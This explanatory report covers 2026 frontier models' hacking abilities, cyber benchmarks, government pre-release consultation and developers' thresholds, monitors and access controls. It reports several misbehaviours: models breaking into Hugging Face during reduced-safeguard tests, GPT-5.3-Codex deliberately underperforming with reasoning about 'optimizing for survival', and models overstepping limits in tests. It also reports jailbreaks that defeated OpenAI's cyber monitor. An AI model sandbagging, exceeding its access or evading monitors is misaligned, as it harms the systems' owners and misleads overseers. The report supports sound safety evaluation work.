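# Advanced coding models, cyber risk and government consultation before release

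## Why skill at writing software is also skill at attacking it

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, write software very well, and in 2026 several proved good at breaking into it too. In April the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a small group of technology companies, so that they could fix their own products first. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it described as its most capable model yet on cyber tasks, then withdrew both under US export controls. The White House issued an executive order on frontier models the same month, and OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request. Fable 5 was back by early July, when Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process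 for measuring what such models can do. Some cyber tests also reached real companies. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, by chaining several exploits, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and found a fourth in August. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber risk, its first model to reach that level.

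In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's account of its own tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's hacking abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. The link between better programming and better hacking is easiest to see by following a single flaw from discovery to repair, which requires defining a few terms.

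A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not intend. The maker repairs it with a patch, a change to the code that users then have to install. A flaw the maker does not yet know about, and so has not fixed, is a zero-day. Once a patch is out, the flaw is called an N-day, and it stays open on every machine without the patch. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to cause an actual break-in or crash. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model can be much better at one than the other. The models that matter here work as agents, running commands and using tools over many steps with little human help.

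### The same work, up to the last step

A toy program asks visitors for their name. The programmer sets aside memory for 64 characters and copies in whatever the visitor types, without checking its length. An input of a thousand characters overflows that space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which may include the address of the code to run after the copying is done. The program then usually crashes, because the overwritten address is meaningless. An attacker who chose the extra characters carefully might instead direct the program to code that serves the attack. Adding a line that rejects names over 64 characters fixes the flaw.

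Real flaws are often as small as this. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, where code with room for 96 bytes accepted up to 400. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The median patch changed seven lines in one file, typically to add a check on a boundary or a value. The median project had about 387,000 lines, so most of the work is finding the flaw.

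| Step | Fixing the toy program | Attacking the toy program |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read the code that a bug report complains about | Read the code that handles input from outside |
| Guess | Suspect that the copying has no length check | Suspect the same |
| Trigger | Write an input that makes the program crash | Write the same input |
| Debug | Watch in a debugger which memory the input overwrites | Watch the same memory |
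| Confirm | Run it again to rule out an accident | Run it again to rule out an accident |
| Finish | Add the check, rerun the input, ship the patch | Shape the input so that the overwritten memory gives control, and get past other defences |

A programmer fixing a bug and an attacker looking for one do the same work from guessing what is wrong to confirming it. They differ mainly in where they start reading the code, since the programmer usually has a complaint about a bug to go on and the attacker may have nothing. That makes a large difference in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the CyberGym flaws when it had a short description of each, and 3.5% when it had only the code.

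CyberGym resembles SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming. Both give an agent a body of code and a written description of a flaw in it. In SWE-bench the agent must fix the flaw, while in CyberGym it must write an input that triggers it. A CyberGym attempt succeeds only if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. Careful programmers write such inputs as tests that fail before a repair and pass after it. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4.1 had to crash a program that reads image files, and it worked much as a programmer investigating a customer's complaint might. It searched the source for the function in the description, worked out the file format, found a sample image among the project's test files, installed a tool for viewing it byte by byte and built a malformed copy. The first copy had no effect, but the program crashed after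 the agent added one byte.

Carlini and colleagues used this loop to look for flaws that nobody had described. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. They then ran Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, with Mythos Preview as its model, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model would read the code, identify a possible flaw, run the program to test it, add debugging output as needed, and report either a bug or that it had found nothing.

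Programming and attacking software also offer similar ways to check results automatically. A test passes or fails, and a program under attack crashes or keeps running. Tools called sanitizers stop a program and report the error when it accesses memory it shouldn't. An agent can use these signals to correct itself without human supervision. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model had found in Firefox, all 112 were real. Logic flaws give no such signal. A login page that admits the wrong people does not crash, so noticing the flaw requires understanding what the page is for. Good programmers use that kind of understanding constantly, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the model's reports of logic flaws nearly as well.

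The last row of the table shows where the two skills differ. An input that crashes a program, which security researchers call a proof of concept, shows that a flaw is real but not that anyone could take control through it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress in turning them into something an attacker could use, and in the common test set-up only Mythos Preview managed to run code of its own choosing, on 21 of the 41. Anthropic ran its own models for this comparison, but the academics who created the benchmark verified the results. Skill at debugging is therefore enough to cause a crash, while going further took considerably more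 ability, which the strongest models gained within a few months.

### What long autonomous work adds

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs around five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. Experts therefore choose their targets carefully, but an agent can look everywhere. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, set separate copies to work on the most promising files, and had a final copy filter out trivial reports. A thousand such runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the total is the fairer measure of cost. Using several models also helps, in addition to repeating runs. The best single model in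 the main CyberGym comparison solved 17.9% of the tasks, while all eleven models together solved 27.2%.

The same procedure extends to as many programs as the budget allows. Wang and colleagues pointed two models at 431 open-source projects without any hint of what might be wrong. GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found seven, including four that both models found. Both models date from 2025, and later ones are much more capable. Attackers could work at a similar scale against live systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, describes researchers' worry that people without much technical skill can now attack thousands of systems at once. In an open letter to businesses, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, the UK minister Liz Kendall wrote that models are becoming able to do work that "previously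 required rare expertise".

Patience also matters because a single flaw is rarely enough against a modern system. An operating system typically shuffles where it stores data, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what lies there. A second flaw that reveals an address is also of little use on its own, but the two together can give the attacker control of the machine. Mythos Preview combined two, three and sometimes four flaws in this way in the Linux kernel. This makes severity a less reliable guide to which bugs defenders should fix first. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both had early access, noted that the model could build high-severity exploits out of low-severity bugs, which busy maintainers leave for later. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, but expect hard barriers to remain valuable.

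How far an agent gets depends on how long it can work without losing track of its task. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this by how long human experts would need for the same cyber tasks. According to Computer Weekly, UK AISI estimated in April 2026 that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months.

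### How closely coding scores track cyber scores

If programming and hacking draw on the same skill, a model's rank on coding tests should predict its rank on security tests. Few studies have measured this directly, and the nearest evidence comes from comparisons of other benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73. Pairs from the same category agreed at 0.79 and pairs from different categories at 0.68, so the subject of a test made less difference than one might expect. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for security. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reached a similar result using factor analysis, a technique used to look for a hidden common cause behind many scores. Across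 156 models and ten benchmarks, one general factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

Some of this agreement arises because newer models do better at nearly everything, so any sample that spans several years will show a high correlation between almost any two tests, as Epoch AI warns about its own figures. Mythos Preview at least fits the pattern. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests long coding tasks, and 83.1% on CyberGym. The next best model scored 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym.

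Extra training on programming alone is another matter. It often does nothing for a model's hacking and can make it worse:

- Wang and colleagues tried three models whose developers had tuned them for SWE-bench. None solved more than 2.0% of CyberGym, in the same comparison in which the best general model solved 17.9%.
- In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained for software engineering did worse on every security benchmark than a general model of the same size and family. Inspection of the series turned up basic failures to follow instructions, a sign that the training had fitted the models too tightly to one sort of task.
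- *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models that share a starting point. The starting model solved 19.68% of a set of capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver must break a small system to find a hidden string. After different further training one descendant solved 4.79% and the other 23.40%.
- The code-focused model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) solved 25% of another such set, inside the 17–27% range of its peers.
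- *TOSSS* (2026), a test of whether models prefer secure code to vulnerable code, found that models optimised for coding do not necessarily do well, although one small coding model beat a larger general model from the same company by 0.680 to 0.480.

These findings are compatible with the correlations if a broad understanding of code, reasoning and persistence carry over to attacking software, but training on one task format does not. On a sample of CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, though its programming knowledge was the same in both cases. The specialised models in these studies were also small by frontier standards. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated by 2026's best models, none of which is a narrow coding specialist. So the claim that coding skill is also hacking skill holds for general models that get better at code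 along with everything else, but may not hold for every model that scores well on SWE-bench.

### Who gains first

Security workers call such an ability dual-use, and The Decoder reports that UK AISI applies the term to AI cyber capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a model that finds flaws quickly helps attackers break in and helps defenders patch first. Even writing exploits has a defensive use, because it shows which flaws deserve attention. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the FreeBSD flaw harmless from the source code alone, assuming that standard protections would stop an attack. The working exploit showed that those protections did not apply.

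The argument that attackers will benefit first is that models have sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. A person still has to check each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. False reports slow repairs further. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes models that produce plausible but false bug reports in seconds, each of which can take up hours or days of an expert's time.

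A published patch also creates a danger, because anyone can compare the code before and after to see what the maker changed. In CyberGym, giving the agent the patch and a trace of the crash greatly raised its success. The interval between disclosure and attack has already shrunk to days in some cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists further arguments that attackers have the advantage. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender must stop every one. Attackers can also tolerate failed attempts and have no services to keep running. The paper gives hospitals as an example of slow patching, since they can hardly switch everything off to install an update.

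Defenders have some advantages too. An intrusion usually takes several steps, and each gives the defender a chance to notice. AI can also repair flaws as well as find them. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. *Cybersecurity AI* set agents to attack and defend live systems against one another. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. This is modest evidence of parity, because the contest did not involve real organisations such as hospitals and, as the paper acknowledges, did not account for long patching times.

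Over a longer period, defenders have an advantage that attackers cannot copy, because they own the code and can scan and fix it before they ship it. A flaw repaired at that stage needs no patch for users to install, and attackers have no earlier release to compare with the fixed one. Secrecy helps less, since anyone can read open-source code, and Carlini and colleagues found Mythos Preview very good at reconstructing the source of closed programs. The same researchers expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, and point to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers when they were new, but are now a routine part of securing open-source software. The experience of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, suggests what the later stage might look like. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already,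 and Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there, with four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer read that as a poor showing by the model, but it could also be a sign that thoroughly scanned code starts to run out of flaws that a model can find.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) puts the race into a mathematical model. Write *g* for the rate at which attacker activity grows, *d* for the rate at which defenders discover vulnerabilities and *p* for the rate at which they effectively patch them. In one version of the model, the defence holds only if

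*g* < min(*d*, *p*),

so the slower of the two defensive rates decides the outcome. To take invented numbers, if *g* is 3, a defender with *d* = 10 and *p* = 2 loses ground, and one with 4 and 4 does not, for less total effort. With a fixed budget the best policy is to keep the two in balance. AI speeds up attack and defence alike, and in the paper's own numerical example it made patching faster, left discovery as the bottleneck and tipped the system into exploitation without limit. Anthropic's figures from April suggest the reverse problem, with discovery far ahead and patching as the slow side.

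The defenders' eventual advantage is therefore plausible, but it depends on their repairing flaws about as fast as models find them, and on who has the models in the meantime. A restricted release is meant to give defenders time to make those repairs, though how much time it gives them is uncertain. AISLE, a security firm, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and whose release nobody can undo, could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. However, its researchers gave those models the relevant section of code, and Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that much of the difficulty is in locating a weak point among millions of lines.

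### Four forms of government involvement

Governments have a view on who gets a model and when, and in 2026 they acted on it in four ways. One is the briefing, in which a developer tells officials before release what a model can do. Anthropic warned US officials about Mythos Preview at least a month before the second week of April, according to Axios reporting cited by Nolan. Another is test access, in which a developer lets a government body evaluate a model for itself before release. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that UK AISI had such access to Mythos Preview.

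A requested limit goes beyond sharing information. A government asks a developer to restrict a release, but does not legally compel it, so the developer may in principle decline. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 is an example. Under a legal restriction, the developer cannot decline, because the government uses binding powers to decide who may use a model, as it did with the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A request may be closer to an order in practice than in law, since a developer that knows the government has those powers has a reason to agree before anyone uses them.

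## What developers test before release and how results become decisions

Officials who receive a briefing or ask for a limit depend heavily on what the developer knows about its model. Developers learn this through two rounds of tests. In one, they measure what the model can do with few restraints and compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. In the other, they test the safeguards, which include refusal training, misuse classifiers, account checks and monitoring. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers both rounds for a coding model launched in February 2026.

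### From puzzles to whole networks

Cyber tests run from small puzzles with known answers to open-ended trials by specialists. The most realistic test that developers can automate is the cyber range, a simulated network where a model can safely attempt a full multi-step attack.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Standard hacking tools and a small vulnerable system | Finding the hidden string | Planning a campaign, deceiving people, adapting to a defender |
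| Reproducing a known vulnerability | A real program with a flaw the testers know, and sometimes a description of it | Triggering the flaw or breaking in through it | Whether the model could find flaws nobody has described |
| Finding a new vulnerability | A current program, usually with its source code | A flaw that testers can reproduce and maintainers accept | How many flaws the model overlooked |
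| Building an exploit | A flaw in a program with some or all of its usual defences | Control of the program or machine | Reaching the target in the first place, and staying unnoticed |
| Cyber range | A simulated network and a goal | Reaching the goal through several linked steps | Alert defenders and the clutter of a real network |
| Trial by outside experts | Whatever the experts choose, often over a longer time | A solved challenge, a new bug or a broken safeguard | Easy comparison between models |

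Capture-the-flag exercises are easy to run and mark, and models have improved on them quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on high-school and college-level puzzles and now uses only professional ones, each requiring at least two linked exploitation steps. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on that set but did much better in OpenAI's cyber range, so the puzzles were no longer measuring the kind of progress that mattered.

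Models are also approaching the maximum score on tests that use known vulnerabilities. The best models of 2026 have nearly reached it on CyberGym, which gives them source code. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 flaws in real web applications, of which it could run 34. In the benchmark's "one-day" setting, the model gets a description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" setting it gets only a general task. The names refer to what the model is told, since the flaws are public in both settings. OpenAI chose the zero-day setting and also withheld the source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside. GPT-5.3-Codex still succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI cautions that flaws in web applications have less operational value than flaws in an operating system.

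Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so a search for new ones can't be scored against a total, but outsiders can check the flaws it finds. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security work, to a small group of vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* reports that an automated system built around the model flagged 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, reproduced 1,724 of them (about three-quarters) and produced working exploits for 948 (55% of those reproduced). According to NDTV, 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. The exploits give an attacker full control of a machine, but only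 if the attacker already has a limited account on it.

The strongest models still differ in their ability to build exploits. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that in ExploitGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, GPT-5.6 Cyber succeeded on 32.1% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 42.4%, and GPT-6 Cyber, which was built for cybersecurity work, on 48.5%.

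OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on the 15 scenarios then in its cyber range. In one, the model has to break into a web application, steal valid credentials and change the access rules to reach other machines. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. A real company would be harder to attack, as OpenAI notes that its scenarios do not yet represent a hardened target, where monitoring could expose an intruder halfway through. They also contain less clutter than a network people have used for years, which makes the right path easier to spot. UK AISI also runs its own ranges.

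Outside experts' findings can contradict the developer's. Irregular, a security lab that OpenAI engaged, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its own private challenges. The model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the older general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking had succeeded in 100%. On vulnerability research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72%, below the other two models' 75% and 80%. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a harder set that requires the model to plan a multi-stage attack and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular used different agent software for at least one of the older models, which may explain some of the gap, but these results are much less alarming than those from OpenAI's own cyber range.

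The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, also had early access. Its specialists ran automated tests, then used the model to look for new bugs in open-source and closed-source software. They found that it was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

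### Drawing out what a model can do

CAISI's observation matters because a model may score low either because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Testers use tools, prompting and computing time to draw out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. A test that stopped after an hour would have missed whatever GPT-5.3-Codex found on the second day.

Irregular allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge, chose the highest reasoning setting, switched on web search and let the model run commands without asking for approval. The software condensed earlier work whenever a session grew too long, so that the model could continue. When the model gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, Irregular resumed the session and made it keep going. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the aim of testing as assessing the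 systems that people will probably build with a model, including tools. It also gives a reason to read the results cautiously, which is that others may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than the developer put into testing for them.

Developers also test versions with the safeguards reduced or switched off, because otherwise a model that refuses to attack a system would get the same score as one that cannot. An attacker might get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, or might steal the model's parameters and train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testing with reduced safeguards has its own dangers. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running this way "to allow for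 full testing of cyber risks".

Repetition is the simplest form of elicitation. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of succeeding in a single attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 50, this comes to about 92%. A model that fails on most attempts is therefore very likely to succeed at least once if someone can make fifty attempts and failures carry no penalty.

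The same model can look weak or strong depending on how testers score repeated attempts. OpenAI's cyber range counts a scenario as passed if any one of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 5% chance per attempt would pass about 56% of the time. OpenAI allows 12 attempts on the capture-the-flag set, but for CVE-Bench it averages single attempts over three runs to measure consistency. The many-attempt figure is mainly relevant to an attacker who scans thousands of websites. It is less relevant to someone trying to stay hidden inside one bank's network, who may get only one chance.

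The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in practice. A model that lacks a necessary technique will still lack it on the fiftieth attempt. Suppose the average success rate across a set of tasks is 5%, but half the tasks have a 10% chance of success and the other half are impossible. After 50 attempts at each task, the model will have solved about 50% of the set, while the formula predicts 92%. Failed attempts can also change the target. One of OpenAI's scenarios temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many alarms, and a real defender might fix the vulnerability altogether. The formula can also underestimate success when an agent keeps notes, since each attempt then builds on the last.

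### The levels that trigger safeguards

Developers need criteria for turning test scores into decisions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that names the level of cyber ability at which stronger safeguards are required, but they define that level differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A High model requires adequate safeguards before release,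 and a Critical model requires them during development as well. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which decides.

These definitions date from April 2025 and still appear to be in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains them. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in training and deployment together. Six weeks later, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber on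 the old scale in November, and no replacement seems to have come out by the middle of that month. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Google DeepMind has a single cyber level, defined by harm. A model reaches it when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The current version, 3.1 of April 2026, also provides for alert thresholds, which a model should cross before it reaches the level. When a model crosses one, Google DeepMind works out how close the model is to the level and prepares a response. If the model has reached the level, the company can release it widely only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining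 risk is tolerable. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some other risks, but none for cyber.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it, and the February 2026 rewrite does not appear to have added one. Anthropic still tests for cyber ability and limited the release of Mythos Preview because of it. It judged that case individually, so outsiders had no published threshold to check the decision against.

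OpenAI's definitions are easier to test against than Google DeepMind's, because a laboratory can observe whether a model automates an attack but has to estimate how much harm would follow. However, OpenAI's definitions still leave a lot to judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and objects to the emphasis on automation, since a model might greatly strengthen human attackers long before it could replace them. It also describes the Critical threshold as extremely high, yet less than a year and a half later OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached it.

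Both policies also let the company consider what its competitors have released. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind may take into account that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for each company alone, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

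### How OpenAI decided on GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". In December it said it was planning as though each new model might do so. The next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short because OpenAI did not find it consistent enough.

To decide what to look for, OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It concluded that each required skill in finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It matched these skills with the professional capture-the-flag set, the cyber range and CVE-Bench, and set a pass mark for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

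GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex on the puzzles and CVE-Bench, though OpenAI read the small rise on CVE-Bench as a possible sign of greater consistency. Most of the improvement was on the cyber range. In one new scenario, the model had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy, reverse-engineer the compiled code and break into the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without help. In another scenario, built around a vulnerability published in 2025, the model had no web access to look up the flaw and found it by probing the service.

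However, the model failed the scenario that required it to evade a network's detection system and the one that required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect traffic. It also failed a scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. Irregular's results were mixed, and the score of zero on CyScenarioBench is direct evidence against the idea that the model could run a whole campaign.

OpenAI argued that the safeguards were warranted because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached High, but it did not claim that the model had done so. It regards passing the three tests as necessary for that level but not sufficient, since none of them includes a properly defended target. Sam Altman, the chief executive, went further in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

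The precaution makes sense because overrating a model does less harm than underrating it. Treating a harmless model as High subjects some security workers to needless refusals and identity checks, whereas underrating a dangerous one gives attackers a powerful tool with weaker controls, and OpenAI may find out only after an attack. One weakness is that a developer who acts on the first warning has less reason to establish what the model can do. OpenAI did go further in its next important case, Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it ran more tests before making the rating definite.

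### Testing the safeguards and choosing whom to trust

Once OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it had to show that its safeguards reduced the risk far enough. It sorts cyber requests into three classes. Low-risk dual-use requests are ordinary or educational security work. High-risk dual-use requests include complex exploitation and large-scale scanning, which are useful to both professionals and attackers. The third class is harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or deploying malware on other people's systems, which OpenAI does not count as dual-use. OpenAI trains the model to help fully with low-risk requests, give safer partial answers to high-risk ones, and refuse harmful ones.

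A monitor then checks the conversation in two stages. First, a fast classifier flags text about cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such text. Flagged text goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies it and can block it. OpenAI tested this second stage on a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed.

| Text checked by the reasoning monitor | Share of dangerous items it caught | Share of flagged items that were dangerous |
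|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The monitor missed about 22 in every 100 dangerous prompts, and about three-quarters of the answers it flagged did not belong in the dangerous classes. The test set was made up of hard cases, so the rates in everyday traffic will differ. OpenAI deliberately chose to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block legitimate work. Much of that burden falls on defenders, because a person testing their own company's network types many of the same things as an attacker. False alarms also slow down the reviewers who are looking for actual attackers.

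Red teams, testers who attack the safeguards on purpose, found many gaps in them. In one campaign they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that would defeat the monitor on all six sample requests. They found six that worked completely and 14 that worked in part. In a second campaign of 2,151 hours, they documented 132 cases in which the monitor should have stepped in and did not. OpenAI judged that neither result should delay the launch, because the monitor was only one layer of the safeguards and the company would repair the gaps.

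UK AISI needed about ten hours to develop a single-message jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. If all the requests were equally hard and the tries independent, each try would have only about a 0.75% chance of success. More probably, the jailbreak worked easily on some requests and never on others. OpenAI responds to such findings by saying that it can still detect users who get past its safeguards. Someone who sends the same prohibited request 200 times gives the company many chances to notice, at least if they use one account.

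Account checks therefore carry much of the weight. OpenAI adds up warning signs for each account over time, and can respond with a warning, a restriction or a ban. Trusted access is the other half of the arrangement, a scheme that gives vetted security workers a less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI calls its version Trusted Access for Cyber, and at the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex it worked as follows:

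1. A user had to log in to reach the model's advanced cyber abilities. Logged-in users had them by default, under monitoring.
2. Anyone who often made high-risk dual-use requests had to verify their identity and join the scheme to keep those abilities. OpenAI could send some of the riskier traffic to a less capable model.
3. Members could use the model for authorised work such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and taking malware apart.
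4. Harmful actions remained forbidden to members, and those who kept asking for them could lose their access.

An identity check establishes who someone is but gives little evidence of what they intend. OpenAI concedes that a malicious user might pass the vetting, that a banned user might return under another name, and that an attacker could split a campaign into small requests that each look harmless. It describes this last risk as under-studied. The company tightened its controls for GPT-6 Cyber. Playtech reports that only approved organisations can use the model, through a programme called Daybreak Red, and that they must use multi-factor authentication and connect from authorised network addresses.

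### Why the results may mislead

Tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities make it look safer than it is, and no tester can prove that a better prompt or another day of computing would not have revealed more. Developers therefore leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind does this with alert thresholds, and OpenAI does it by acting when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a given capability level. If abilities are growing quickly, a margin may become too narrow within months, so Google DeepMind runs its tests more often or moves the alert threshold when progress speeds up.

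A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found that it sometimes underperformed on purpose when asked about subjects such as biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report this for cyber tasks, but a model that did the same in a cyber range would get a misleadingly low score. When testers check a model's conduct, the risk is instead that it notices the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym that imitates the Hugging Face incident, and GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits there in fewer than 1% of trials, against about 5% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The Insider adds that OpenAI still worries about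 this risk and tries to make test conditions resemble real use. More realistic tests and reading the model's reasoning both help, but a model's failure to attack still doesn't prove that it is unable to. A successful attack is much firmer evidence of ability, because a model cannot fake a working exploit for an unknown flaw.

Leaked tasks raise scores. The puzzles in OpenAI's capture-the-flag set and the flaws in CVE-Bench are public, so solutions may have been in a model's training data. Private and newly written tasks reduce this problem. GPT-5.3-Codex's clearest gain came in a cyber range OpenAI built itself. It solved two of the four scenarios new to that round, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of them, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the gain.

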